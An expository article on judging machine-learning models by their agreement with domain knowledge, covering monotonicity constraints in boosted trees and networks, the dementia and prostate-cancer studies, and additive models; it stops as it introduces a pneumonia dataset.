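# Interpretability as agreement with domain knowledge: checking machine-learning models against known effects, causes and physical laws

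## What it means to check a model against expert knowledge

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand what a model does and why. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of methods for models that read brain scans, notes that the field still has no formal definition of the word and that its meaning often depends on the application. One account, with roots in the 1990s, builds on that dependence by defining a model as interpretable when it agrees with what specialists in its subject already know about which way an effect runs, what causes what, and which quantities stay constant. Domain knowledge is what those specialists hold to be true of their subject, independently of the model. Conformance is agreement between a model and a stated piece of that knowledge.

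A predictive model is a rule for turning inputs into a prediction, for example a patient's age, blood pressure and test results into a risk of stroke. In machine learning, an algorithm searches many possible rules for one that fits the training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. The developers then test the rule on cases they held back from training. A good score on this test means that the model predicts well on cases like those it learned from, but doesn't show how it reaches its predictions.

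Sometimes a model reaches its predictions in a way that is plainly wrong. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network that Zech and colleagues trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They noticed that its predictions depended on the word "portable" in the image, a label for a type of X-ray machine. A model like this can do well in testing and then lose much of its accuracy when a hospital changes its equipment. Researchers call this the Clever Hans phenomenon, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements. Rudin adds that the problem could never have gone unnoticed in an interpretable model, but the case doesn't support so strong a claim, since Zech and colleagues found the problem in a network that was not interpretable. Still, any radiologist knows that a machine's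 label is not a sign of pneumonia, and checks against expert knowledge are meant to use that kind of knowledge.

### A definition that changes with the subject

In July 1994 the French computer scientist Yves Kodratoff gave a lecture in Vienna on industrial uses of machine learning. He had looked for a technical lesson common to all of them and found none. Some users wanted very simple algorithms and others very complex ones, and some had noisy data while others could tolerate no noise. The only common factor, according to his abstract in *The Comprehensibility Manifesto* (Kodratoff, 1994), was that users wanted to comprehend the results. He asked his colleagues to stop giving accuracy "absolute supremacy" and to study comprehensibility, because nobody yet understood what it was.

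Rudin cites Kodratoff, together with a 2014 position paper by Freitas on comprehensible classification models, for the claim that interpretability is specific to a domain and so can have no all-purpose definition. What she offers is a description of the usual case. Developers restrict the form that an interpretable model can take, either to make it serve some person's purpose or to make it respect what specialists know about the structure of their subject. Her examples of such knowledge are:

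- monotonicity, where the prediction never falls (or never rises) when one input rises and the others stay fixed;
- causality, where the model follows what brings the outcome about;
- additivity, where the prediction is a sum of separate terms, each depending on one or two inputs;
- physical constraints, such as the conservation of energy.

For tabular data, she adds sparsity, meaning that the model uses few inputs, rules or terms, because people can hold only a handful of items in mind at once. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a short review of the field, gives nearly the same list of the usual properties of an interpretable model.

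The list mixes claims about the world with properties of models. One claim about the world is that the risk of stroke does not fall as blood pressure rises. Additivity and sparsity mostly describe a model's form, and a specialist would seldom assert them as facts about a disease. They are useful because they let a specialist see what the model does and compare it with what she knows.

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish syntactic from epistemic interpretability. Syntactic interpretability is a person's ability to follow and apply the model, while epistemic interpretability is the model's agreement with existing domain knowledge. Their example is a model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered ones, which is easy to apply but doesn't fit anything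 known about weather. They also call epistemic interpretability "justifiability", a term they take from Martens and Baesens. One model is more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints that the user's prior knowledge imposes.

Authors disagree about how much a model's interpretability depends on its agreement with domain knowledge. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) argues that where a domain requires a structure, as medical risk scoring requires monotonicity, an unconstrained deep network does not count as interpretable for that domain, however accurate it is. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models, where a person understands how all the variables work together, to lightly constrained models, such as those whose output must increase with one particular input. The spectrum seems the better description, because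 a model can satisfy every constraint a specialist has written down and still be too complicated for her to follow.

### Writing knowledge into the training problem

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, turn the definition into mathematics. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Theirs adds two places where domain knowledge can enter:

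$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) \; + \; C \cdot \text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

$$\text{subject to } \text{InterpretabilityConstraint}(f)$$

Here $f$ is a candidate model and $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models that the algorithm searches, such as all decision trees. Each $z_i$ is one of the $n$ training cases, usually a set of inputs together with the true outcome. The loss grows as the prediction for a case gets worse, so the first term is the average error. The penalty grows as the model departs from what the specialists asked for. The constant $C$ sets how the two are weighted against each other. The last line is a condition that any model the algorithm returns must meet.

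A condition in the last line is a hard constraint, which the model cannot break. A penalty expresses a soft constraint, which the model can break, but doing so increases the penalty. An example from *Interpretable Set Functions* (2018) can be written either way. A shop wants to predict a product's sales from its customer reviews, and the staff know that a higher star rating on a review should never lower the predicted sales. A hard constraint rules out every function that falls anywhere as a rating rises. A soft constraint might instead add the size of every such fall that the algorithm finds on a sample of products to the penalty. When $C$ is zero the penalty has no effect, and as $C$ grows the soft constraint comes close to the hard one.

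The size of $C$ is easy to interpret when the loss is the share of training cases that the model gets wrong and the penalty is the number of conditions in the model. Rudin explains that a value of 0.01 then means the algorithm will add a condition only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin and colleagues suggest setting $C$ either from the user's own view of the trade-off or by cross-validation, which means holding back parts of the data in turn and keeping the value that predicts best on them. But if a shortcut like the word "portable" also works on the held-back cases, cross-validation will favour a small $C$ and leave the shortcut in place.

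The choice between hard and soft constraints depends on how sure the specialists are. No amount of data can overturn a hard constraint, which is an advantage if the constraint is true and a serious fault if it is not. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, encountered this problem with a program that learned rules for spotting early dementia and discarded any condition that contradicted the specialists' expectations, regardless of its statistical support. They planned to soften the constraint so that the program would prefer conforming conditions but could accept a violation when no conforming condition was informative enough. With a soft constraint, somebody has to inspect the finished model for violations, whereas a hard constraint guarantees that there are none.

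Neither version is easy to set up. Rudin and colleagues note that the optimisation can be computationally hard, and that it may take several rounds with domain experts to find out what the penalty should measure. Even then, the solution may not be interpretable enough to use.

### Outputs, computation and explanation

The claim that a model agrees with expert knowledge can refer to the model's outputs, the computation that produces them, or the explanation shown to a user. One of these can agree with expert knowledge while another does not.

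The guarantee for the sales model concerns its outputs. *Interpretable Set Functions* stresses that this guarantee holds however complex the learned model is, because each layer of the network is monotonic and a chain of monotonic layers is monotonic too. A manager can therefore rely on it without understanding anything else about the network. Fürnkranz and colleagues hold that a person must comprehend a model before she can check it against existing knowledge, which is right for most models, but a property that the designers have built in and proved is an exception. The guarantee covers only that property, so a network that never lowers its estimate of pneumonia risk as a patient's temperature rises could still depend on the word "portable".

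Conformance of the computation further requires that the model reach its prediction by steps a specialist would accept. A specialist can check this directly when the model is short enough to read. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. A criminologist can read these rules and identify any that she disagrees with.

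Nobody can read the computation in a large neural network, so developers often use a separate method to explain it. The resulting explanation can match the model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin gives the example of a black-box model of reoffending that uses age and criminal history but does not explicitly use race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, a second model could imitate the first fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black. That rule might summarize the predictions accurately, but it would be a false account of what the black box computes.

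Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well a model captures the relationships in the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. A specialist who compares an explanation with her knowledge of the subject is testing both at once. If the explanation seems wrong to her, the fault may lie in the model or in the method that produced the explanation. If it seems right, the model and the explanation may both be sound, or the explanation may be inaccurate and hide the flaws of a bad model.

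In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and they argue that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and believes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction.

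They also describe a fictional system that marks the words in a text that supposedly mattered to its answer. When the answer is right, the system marks random content words, and when it is wrong, random punctuation. Users would make better decisions with this system than without it, because sensible-looking marks accompany correct answers. But the marks are unrelated to how the system reached its answers, so better decisions by users are not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

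From this, Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People who need an explanation do not already understand the model, so they can only say whether the explanation looks right. Scoring explanations against answers that humans wrote in advance has a similar problem, because those answers record what the model ought to do. An expert's approval therefore measures plausibility, and researchers have to test faithfulness separately, for example by erasing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the prediction changes. Such tests are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that a language model's explanations can be fluent and persuasive while missing the steps that led to the output, and that researchers cannot observe the decision process itself, so they rely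 on proxies, each with its own assumptions.

Rudin's answer is to use models that serve as their own explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs proof. Their example is attention, a component of language networks that assigns weights to words. Some researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. The objection is strong against neural networks with a readable part attached, but much weaker against a three-rule list, because the text of the rules is the whole computation.

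### Many models that fit the same data

Training data rarely single out one best model, so domain knowledge can help choose among the models that fit. In a small example from Pazzani and colleagues, a parallel computer searched for every decision tree (a flow chart of questions ending in a prediction) that correctly classified a set of 20 training examples, and found more than 25,000.

The count comes from earlier work by Murphy and Pazzani, *Exploring the Decision Forest*. Each case had five yes-or-no features, A, B, X, Y and Z, so only 32 different cases were possible. The true rule was "yes if X, Y and Z all hold, or if A and B both hold". The program saw 20 cases and had to predict the other 12. The number of trees is so large because the 20 cases leave $2^{12}$, or 4,096, ways to fill in the other 12 answers, and many different trees can express the same set of answers. Murphy and Pazzani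 list the average number of trees of each size over 100 runs. These averages add up to roughly 27,000 trees that fit the training cases, of which only about 400, or about one in seventy, also got all 12 unseen cases right.

Preferring the simplest tree does not solve the problem. No tree with fewer than eight questions can express the true rule, so every smaller tree that fitted the training cases got some other cases wrong. Trees with seven questions made fewer errors on average than trees with six. Still, of two randomly chosen trees of different sizes, the smaller was more often the better one.

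Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. This is called model multiplicity, and the set of those models is called the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Multiplicity also occurs in real applications. Rudin compares the three-rule arrest model with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that is widely used in American courts and needs more than 130 items of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

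Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains at least one model that people can understand, so insisting on interpretability need not reduce accuracy. She presents this partly as a suspicion, and her argument is that such models exist; it doesn't show how to find them. Murdoch and colleagues are more cautious, noting that constraints shrink the space of possible models, which can lower predictive accuracy on complex problems.

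### The argument for trust

The main reason to trust a model more when it agrees with domain knowledge is that many models can fit the training data equally well but disagree about new cases. Domain knowledge can help choose between them because it also applies to cases that nobody has collected yet. If the knowledge is true, discarding the models that violate it removes only wrong models, so a model chosen from the rest should be more accurate on new cases.

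The five-feature problem illustrates this, although Murphy and Pazzani did not run the test. Suppose the training set contains a case where only A and B hold and the answer is yes. An unseen case is identical except that X also holds. Some trees that fit the training data will predict yes for the unseen case, and others will predict no. Suppose a specialist knows only that none of the five features ever counts against a yes. The specialist can then rule out every tree that predicts no, without having seen the case or knowing the true rule.

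Agreement with expert knowledge should help most when new cases differ from the training data, which is also when a test on held-back data is least informative. *Interpretable Set Functions* describes monotonicity constraints as robust to a shift between training and later use. When new cases resemble the old ones, there may be no visible gain. In the dementia study, the constrained rules were about as accurate as the unconstrained ones on other patients from the same database.

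The argument depends on three conditions. First, the knowledge must be true, because a false constraint can rule out the correct model and keep only wrong ones. The definition of justifiability by Fürnkranz and colleagues doesn't prevent this, since it counts violations of what the user believes, which may be false. Second, the check must test what the model actually computes. A proof that a network is monotonic does this for that one property, but an expert's approval of an unfaithful explanation does not. Third, someone must be able to carry out the check. They need the expertise to state the right constraints, and they must be able to follow the model or a test of it. Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models.

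Rudin and colleagues note that even where all three hold, an interpretable model can produce distrust as easily as trust. In their words, such models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". If a risk score is readable, a doctor can see that it ignores a symptom she considers decisive, and she then has good reason to set it aside. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) reach a similar position in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, arguing that people want explanations mostly when they cannot fully specify what they require of a system, for instance because nobody can list every situation in which it might fail. An explanation that does not match the known causal structure then exposes a possible problem. A match is weaker evidence, because the specialist has compared the model only with the requirements she could state.

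## Constraining the direction of an effect

Often the most that a specialist can say with confidence about an input is which way its effect runs. A cancer doctor may not know by how much a more advanced tumour lowers a patient's chance of living ten years, but she is sure that it doesn't raise it. A monotonicity constraint turns this knowledge into a condition on the model. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a page in the manual of a popular machine-learning library, defines a prediction $f$ as increasing in an input when

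$$f(x_1, \ldots, x, \ldots, x_n) \le f(x_1, \ldots, x', \ldots, x_n) \quad \text{whenever } x \le x'$$

For a decreasing constraint, the sign between the two predictions becomes $\ge$. The constraint compares pairs of cases that differ only in the constrained input, including pairs that nobody has observed. If patients with advanced tumours outlive the others in some dataset because they are younger, this doesn't contradict the doctor. The definition also lets the prediction stay the same, so a model that ignores an input satisfies any monotonicity constraint on it.

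### How algorithms enforce a direction

A linear model predicts with a weighted sum, $f = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \ldots + b_nx_n$. Raising $x_j$ by one unit changes the prediction by $b_j$, whatever the other inputs are, so the model is non-decreasing in $x_j$ exactly when $b_j \geq 0$. To constrain the direction of an effect, the algorithm only has to restrict the sign of its coefficient. If only one coefficient is constrained to be non-negative and its best unconstrained value is negative, the constrained fit sets it to zero, which removes that input from the model. *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods* (Buckmann and Potjagailo, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, cites Campbell and Thompson (2008), who found that sign limits made linear forecasts of stock returns significantly more accurate.

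Linear models assume that every effect is a straight line, which is a much stronger assumption than fixing its direction. In *Monotonicity Hints*, Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996) described monotonic models as a neglected middle ground between linear models and neural networks, which can approximate almost any smooth function.

Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, belong to this middle ground. The algorithm trains each tree to correct the errors of the trees before it. It grows a tree by repeatedly splitting the cases at a threshold on one input and giving each resulting group, called a leaf, its own value. Suppose the predicted risk of stroke must never fall as blood pressure rises, and the algorithm considers a split at a pressure of 140. It allows the split if the leaf below 140 would get the value 0.2 and the leaf above it 0.6. If the values were reversed,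 it would reject the split, however much the split would reduce the error.

Checking each split separately is not enough. The algorithm might next split the low-pressure branch by age and give the older patients there a value of 0.7. An older patient's predicted risk would then drop from 0.7 to 0.6 as her pressure rose above 140, even though each split passed its own check. To prevent this, the algorithm uses the midpoint of the two original values, 0.4, as a ceiling for every later value in the left branch and a floor for every later value in the right branch. The older patients in the left branch can then get at most 0.4. With these limits, no tree's prediction falls as blood pressure rises, so the sum of the trees' predictions doesn't either.

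*A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) describes the midpoint rule as the method then used by LightGBM, another boosting library. XGBoost's manual states the guarantee and explains how to request it by entering 1, −1 or 0 for each input, but doesn't mention the bounds. Buckmann and Potjagailo report that XGBoost tracks the lowest and highest permitted values as each tree grows.

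The midpoint is a stricter bound than monotonicity requires. In an example from Auguste and colleagues, the first split gives values of 0.3 and 0.6, so no prediction in the left branch may exceed 0.45. A second input then divides the right branch into leaves of 0.5 and 0.8. One group of cases on the left has a true value of 0.7 and differs from the 0.8 leaf only in the constrained input. Predicting 0.7 for this group would preserve monotonicity, but the bound limits the prediction to 0.45. A looser method, which uses the lowest value on the right as the ceiling, allows 0.5, and a slower one, which works out which leaves need comparing, allows 0.7. On census data, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, Auguste and colleagues' best method reduced LightGBM's loss by only about 0.1% once training had reached its best point. The strictness therefore seems to matter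 little in boosting, where later trees can make up for earlier ones, though Buckmann and Potjagailo cite evidence that it biases deeper trees considerably more.

A neural network's design can provide the same guarantee. Each unit in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function, usually one that never decreases. With such a function, if none of the weights between an input and the output is negative, raising that input cannot lower the prediction.

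A lattice is a lookup table with interpolation between its entries. With two inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the table stores a value $\theta$ for each of the four corners, and the prediction is

$$f(x_1,x_2) = (1-x_1)(1-x_2)\,\theta_{00} + x_1(1-x_2)\,\theta_{10} + (1-x_1)x_2\,\theta_{01} + x_1x_2\,\theta_{11}$$

As $x_1$ rises, $f$ changes at the rate $(1-x_2)(\theta_{10}-\theta_{00}) + x_2(\theta_{11}-\theta_{01})$, a weighted average of two differences between corners. If $\theta_{10}\ge\theta_{00}$ and $\theta_{11}\ge\theta_{01}$, the prediction therefore never decreases in $x_1$ anywhere. An algorithm can enforce these two inequalities on the stored values while it learns the table.

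According to Buckmann and Potjagailo, networks designed to be monotonic have tended to be less flexible or slower to train, though recent designs have reduced both problems. A soft constraint works with any network, but certifying afterwards that the trained network is monotonic everywhere takes a lot of extra computation.

### The dementia experiment

Pazzani and colleagues tested whether such constraints make rules more acceptable to doctors. They used records from an Alzheimer's disease registry, each containing a patient's age, sex, years of education and results on two short tests of memory and orientation. Their program, FOCL, learned to classify patients as normal or mildly impaired using a decision list, a series of if-then rules tried in order until one applies. It built each rule one condition at a time, adding the most informative condition it could find.

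Some of these lists made little sense. One classified patients with more than five years of schooling as normal if they knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street. In the constrained version, the program discarded any condition that treated a mistake as a sign of health or a correct answer as a sign of impairment. It also had to treat greater age as a sign of impairment and more education as a sign of health.

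The researchers ran 50 trials, each with 210 patients for training and 105 others for testing. Two neurologists then rated how willing they would be to follow each of 32 lists in screening. The lists were in random order, with 16 of each kind.

| | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test patients | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Conditions per list | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Violations per list | 2.13 | 0 |
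| Willingness, neurologist on the project (0–10) | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Willingness, outside neurologist (0–10) | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Almost half the conditions in an unconstrained list ran in the wrong direction, and removing them did not reduce accuracy. Pazzani and colleagues give two reasons why such conditions appear. First, the program chooses the later conditions in a rule from the few cases left by the earlier ones, where chance patterns are common. Second, several conditions are often about equally informative, and the program picks one without regard to its direction. Before a step that shortened them, the lists averaged 18.63 conditions and 12.13 violations. Shortening removed most of the violations but not all, which fits the first reason fairly well.

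The researchers also reversed every constraint, so that greater age, for example, could only count as a sign of health. Accuracy on test patients fell to 88.1%, a statistically significant drop, so the gain from correct constraints doesn't come merely from giving the program fewer options. But the drop was small even with every direction backwards, which suggests that test accuracy is a poor way to check whether a model has its directions right.

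Both neurologists preferred the constrained lists by a margin that chance would rarely produce, but that calculation treats the lists as the sample. It implies that these two raters would probably prefer other constrained lists too, but doesn't show whether other neurologists would. One of the two had worked on the project for about a year and knew that its aim was comprehensible rules. The other had no connection with the project and didn't know its aim, yet the gap in that neurologist's ratings was nearly as large (2.13 points against 2.31), so knowledge of the aim is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

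The outside neurologist was unwilling to use even the constrained lists. A sample list in the paper suggests a possible reason. Its last rule classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, so a retired professor who failed every question would pass the screening. The rule still satisfies the constraints, because more education never counts against a patient.

Willingness was more strongly correlated with the number of violations than with the number of conditions. The correlations with violations were 0.43 for the neurologist on the project and 0.62 for the other, compared with 0.21 and 0.02 for conditions. However, the program had shortened all the lists, and the two kinds differed in average length by less than 10%, so length had little chance to affect willingness. The result supports the view that direction matters more than length among short lists, but a doctor faced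 with 18 conditions might well care about both.

*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), a follow-up by the same researchers, added a second problem, assessing the risk of what doctors then called mental retardation. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them. The first result is therefore less likely to have been peculiar to dementia screening.

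### What a constraint costs

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tried the same approach with a modern algorithm and far more data. They predicted whether 85,432 American men would be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. Five clinicians answered a survey about the direction of each input's effect when the other inputs are held fixed. Where most of the clinicians agreed on a direction, the team discussed it with its main clinical collaborator. The team then constrained 9 of the 23 inputs, including age and tumour stage, so that predicted survival could not rise as any of these inputs increased.

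An unconstrained XGBoost model, trained on about 68,000 of the patients, predicted survival that went up and down erratically as the tumour stage rose. The same happened with other inputs, and even in ranges with plenty of data. The constrained model's predictions did not fluctuate in this way, and both models had an AUC of 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) With only 100 or 200 training patients, the constrained model was more accurate. This is consistent with *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich, 2005), which proposed such constraints as a substitute for missing data. In larger samples, the two kinds of model scored about the same but still gave individual patients different predictions. Constraints that contradicted the clinicians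 made performance worse, as in the dementia study.

Vallon and colleagues also asked six clinicians to compare the two models on 216 patients, 36 for each clinician. For every patient, the clinician saw a bar chart from each model of the inputs that contributed most to its prediction, without being told how the models differed. Clinicians were more likely to prefer the constrained model when the two models' contributions differed more, with the odds rising by about a third for each unit of difference. The clinicians were better blinded than the neurologist on the dementia project. But only one clinician assessed each patient's charts, so the experiment can't measure how often clinicians would disagree. They were also judging attributions (scores for how much each input contributed), which may not describe either model accurately.

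In banking, constraints sometimes reduce performance more. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained models with and without constraints on five public datasets of loans and company bankruptcies, using three boosting libraries. The constraints reduced AUC by between almost nothing and 2.9% of its value. The loss was typically below 0.2% on the large datasets and around 2 to 3% on smaller ones with many constrained inputs. In the prostate study, by contrast, constraints helped most when data were scarce. The number of constraints may explain part of the difference, because each additional one could be wrong. Koklev left inputs with ambiguous effects unconstrained, but a widely accepted economic rule can still fail in a particular set of companies.

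Constraints can be wrong even if they barely reduce a model's accuracy. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) argues that the reported loss of accuracy depends largely on the unconstrained inputs and on how researchers split the data into training and test sets. The ablation gap is the accuracy that a model loses without the constrained inputs. It limits the loss from monotonicity constraints because a model that ignores those inputs satisfies any such constraint on them, so the best constrained model is at least as accurate as the best model without them. If other inputs carry the same information, the gap is close to zero, and even a constraint in the wrong direction will barely reduce accuracy. A bank that reports a tiny loss of accuracy should therefore also report how much the constrained inputs contribute.

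### Separating demand from supply

Economists also use directional constraints to divide a prediction into parts. Central banks want to know whether high inflation comes from strong demand or from problems with supply, because the two call for different policies. Buckmann and Potjagailo describe a model of British inflation that they built with Schnattinger. It adds up the contributions of five blocks of boosted trees, one for the trend in inflation and four for global and domestic demand and supply.

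An indicator such as unemployment appears in both a demand block and a supply block, with opposite constraints. Trees in the demand block may use only splits where lower unemployment goes with higher inflation, while those in the supply block may use only splits where the two move together. The algorithm trains up to 200 trees per block and fits each block given the others, so the history of many indicators determines how much of a given month's inflation it assigns to each block.

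In forecasts of months outside the training data, this model did about as well as an unconstrained boosted model and a random forest, which averages many separate trees. Without the constraints, the division into blocks showed no plausible cycles in demand and understated the role of supply. These results give only limited support to the constrained division. A forecast tests only the sum of the blocks, and many divisions can have the same sum. Calling the constrained division more plausible means that it agrees with economic theory, which is where the constraints came from. Buckmann and Potjagailo say that the model remains predictive and does not fully identify economic causes.

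### Steering the average response

Sometimes specialists know the shape of an effect as well as its direction. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, use such knowledge to train neural networks. Partial dependence is a model's average response to an input. To compute it, one sets the input to a chosen value in all $N$ training cases, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the predictions:

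$$PD(x_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\left(x_k, x_{-k}^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $x_k$ is the chosen value and $x_{-k}^{(i)}$ stands for the other inputs of case $i$. Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. Analysts usually draw the curve after training to see what a model has learned. Claes and colleagues instead make it part of training, by minimising

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{prediction error} \;+\; \lambda\times\text{distance between the curve and the known shape}$$

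This is a soft constraint weighted by $\lambda$. The specialist does not need to know the exact curve. For example, the researchers assumed that concrete's strength grows with the logarithm of its age, $\phi_0\ln(\text{age})+\phi_1$. Training estimated the two constants by alternating between the network and the curve.

With 100 training samples of concrete, the steered networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and with 50 or 25 samples they were more accurate. The difference was much larger when the researchers trained the networks only on concrete up to 15 days old and tested them on older samples. Ordinary networks did badly, and steering them only at the ages in the training data helped little or made their predictions worse. Imposing the logarithmic shape at evenly spaced ages across the whole range brought the error close to that of networks trained on all ages. The researchers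 found the same pattern when predicting the acidity of lakes and rivers from alkalinity.

These results support the argument that agreement with domain knowledge is most useful when new cases differ from the training data. The networks had no measurements of old concrete, only a true statement about how it behaves. The assumed shape did not have to be exact to reduce errors outside the training range, but it had to be reasonably close to the real one for the method to be robust.

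### Where a direction fails

Some effects change direction. In an example from XGBoost's manual, the simulated outcome rises overall with one input but also goes up and down in a regular wave. The unconstrained model reproduces the wave, while the constrained model smooths it away. Because the wave is in the data by design, the constrained model describes them less accurately.

In medicine, forcing a U-shaped risk to increase can do more harm. Suppose three equally large groups of patients, with low, normal and high body weight, have true risks of 30%, 10% and 40%. Among models whose predicted risk never falls as weight rises, the one with the smallest squared error predicts 20%, 20% and 40%. It understates the risk to underweight patients by a third and doubles the estimate for patients of normal weight, yet its predictions would look right to anyone who expects risk to grow with weight.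 One remedy is to leave such inputs unconstrained, and another is to split them. Buckmann and Potjagailo mention a model of economic downturns by Chalaux and Turner, who note that both a strong rise in house prices over five years and a sharp fall in the last quarter can signal a downturn. If the changes over the two periods are separate inputs, each can be constrained in its own direction.

Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem. Experts usually learn the direction of an effect from cases in which many things vary together, while the formal constraint holds all other inputs fixed. An estate agent knows that houses with more bedrooms cost more. But if the model also includes floor area, adding a bedroom while holding the area fixed means smaller rooms, and the price may fall. A constraint that the price must rise with the number of bedrooms would then be wrong, even though the agent is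 right about houses on the market. An unrecorded input can also reverse the direction of an effect in the data, as the treatment of patients with asthma did in the pneumonia model of the next section.

The survey in the prostate study told clinicians to assume that other features stayed fixed, but some features are hard to imagine changing alone. The nine constrained inputs include the overall stage of the cancer and the separate scores for the tumour, lymph nodes and distant spread that doctors use to work out that stage. No patient's overall stage rises while all of its components stay the same. Partial dependence has a similar weakness, since it averages over combinations of inputs that may never occur. Claes and colleagues found no harm from this in a simulated problem with correlated inputs, but they had given the network the true shape. They suggest that steering may even help by making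 a network use the input the specialist named instead of a correlated one.

The direction of an effect can also hold on average but fail within a subgroup. Suppose a higher dose of a drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in 80% of patients and lowers it by 20 points in the rest. The average effect is a gain of 4 points, so a doctor would be right to say that the higher dose helps on average. But a hard monotonicity constraint applies to every combination of inputs, so a model constrained to match the doctor's claim can't predict that the higher dose lowers any patient's chance of recovery. At best, it can predict no effect for the 20% of patients the higher dose harms.

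Steering by partial dependence can cause a different error because it constrains only the average effect. A network could satisfy it with the correct effects, with a gain of 4 points for everyone, or with a harmful effect assigned to the wrong patients. Training must then select among these by prediction error, and with few data it may select a wrong one. Checking a finished model by its partial dependence curve, as Vallon and colleagues did, has the same limitation, because opposite effects in two subgroups can cancel out. Claes and colleagues propose constraining each case's own response curve instead, which would require specialists to know how the effect differs between cases.

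## Reading and editing an additive model term by term

Specialists have to state a monotonicity constraint before training, so it can only prevent mistakes they anticipate. With an additive model, they can also look for mistakes after training. Because the prediction is a sum of separate terms, they can view each term as a graph and compare it with what they know. If a graph looks wrong, they can change it without retraining the model.

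### From a sum to a set of graphs

A generalized additive model has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, $E[y]$ is the probability $p$ that it happens. The function $g$ converts this probability into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value, so the sum of the terms doesn't have to stay between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta_0$ is the log-odds before the other terms are added, and each $f_j$ is a curve that the algorithm learns for one input. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

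Some effects depend on two inputs at once, so an extended version adds pairwise terms:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

A heat map can show a pairwise term, with colour marking the size of its contribution.

The most common modern version, the explainable boosting machine, learns the curves with small decision trees. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes the procedure. The algorithm trains a tiny tree on one input, adds a small fraction of its output to the model, and moves on to the next input, repeating this for up to thousands of rounds. Each tree uses only one input, so the trees for that input add up to a single curve. The algorithm then looks for pairs of inputs that explain the remaining errors. Finally, it shifts each curve so that its average over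 the training cases is zero, and adjusts the constant to compensate. Without this step, the heights of the curves would be arbitrary, because one could raise one curve by 1 and lower another by 1 without changing any prediction.

In a model of death from pneumonia, for example, the constant might be about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. If the age curve is at −0.27 for a patient of 45 and +0.35 for one of 86, and each patient's other terms add up to zero, their totals are −2.47 and −1.85, which correspond to risks of about 8% and 14%.

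*SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies these models to genetic sequences, describes a way to read any curve. The reader finds where the curve changes, then checks how many cases support the change. A histogram under the graph shows the number of cases at each value.

### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, the Cost-Effective Health Care project tried to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the project's first dataset, drawn from the records of 78 American hospitals. It covered 14,199 adults, about one in nine of whom had died.

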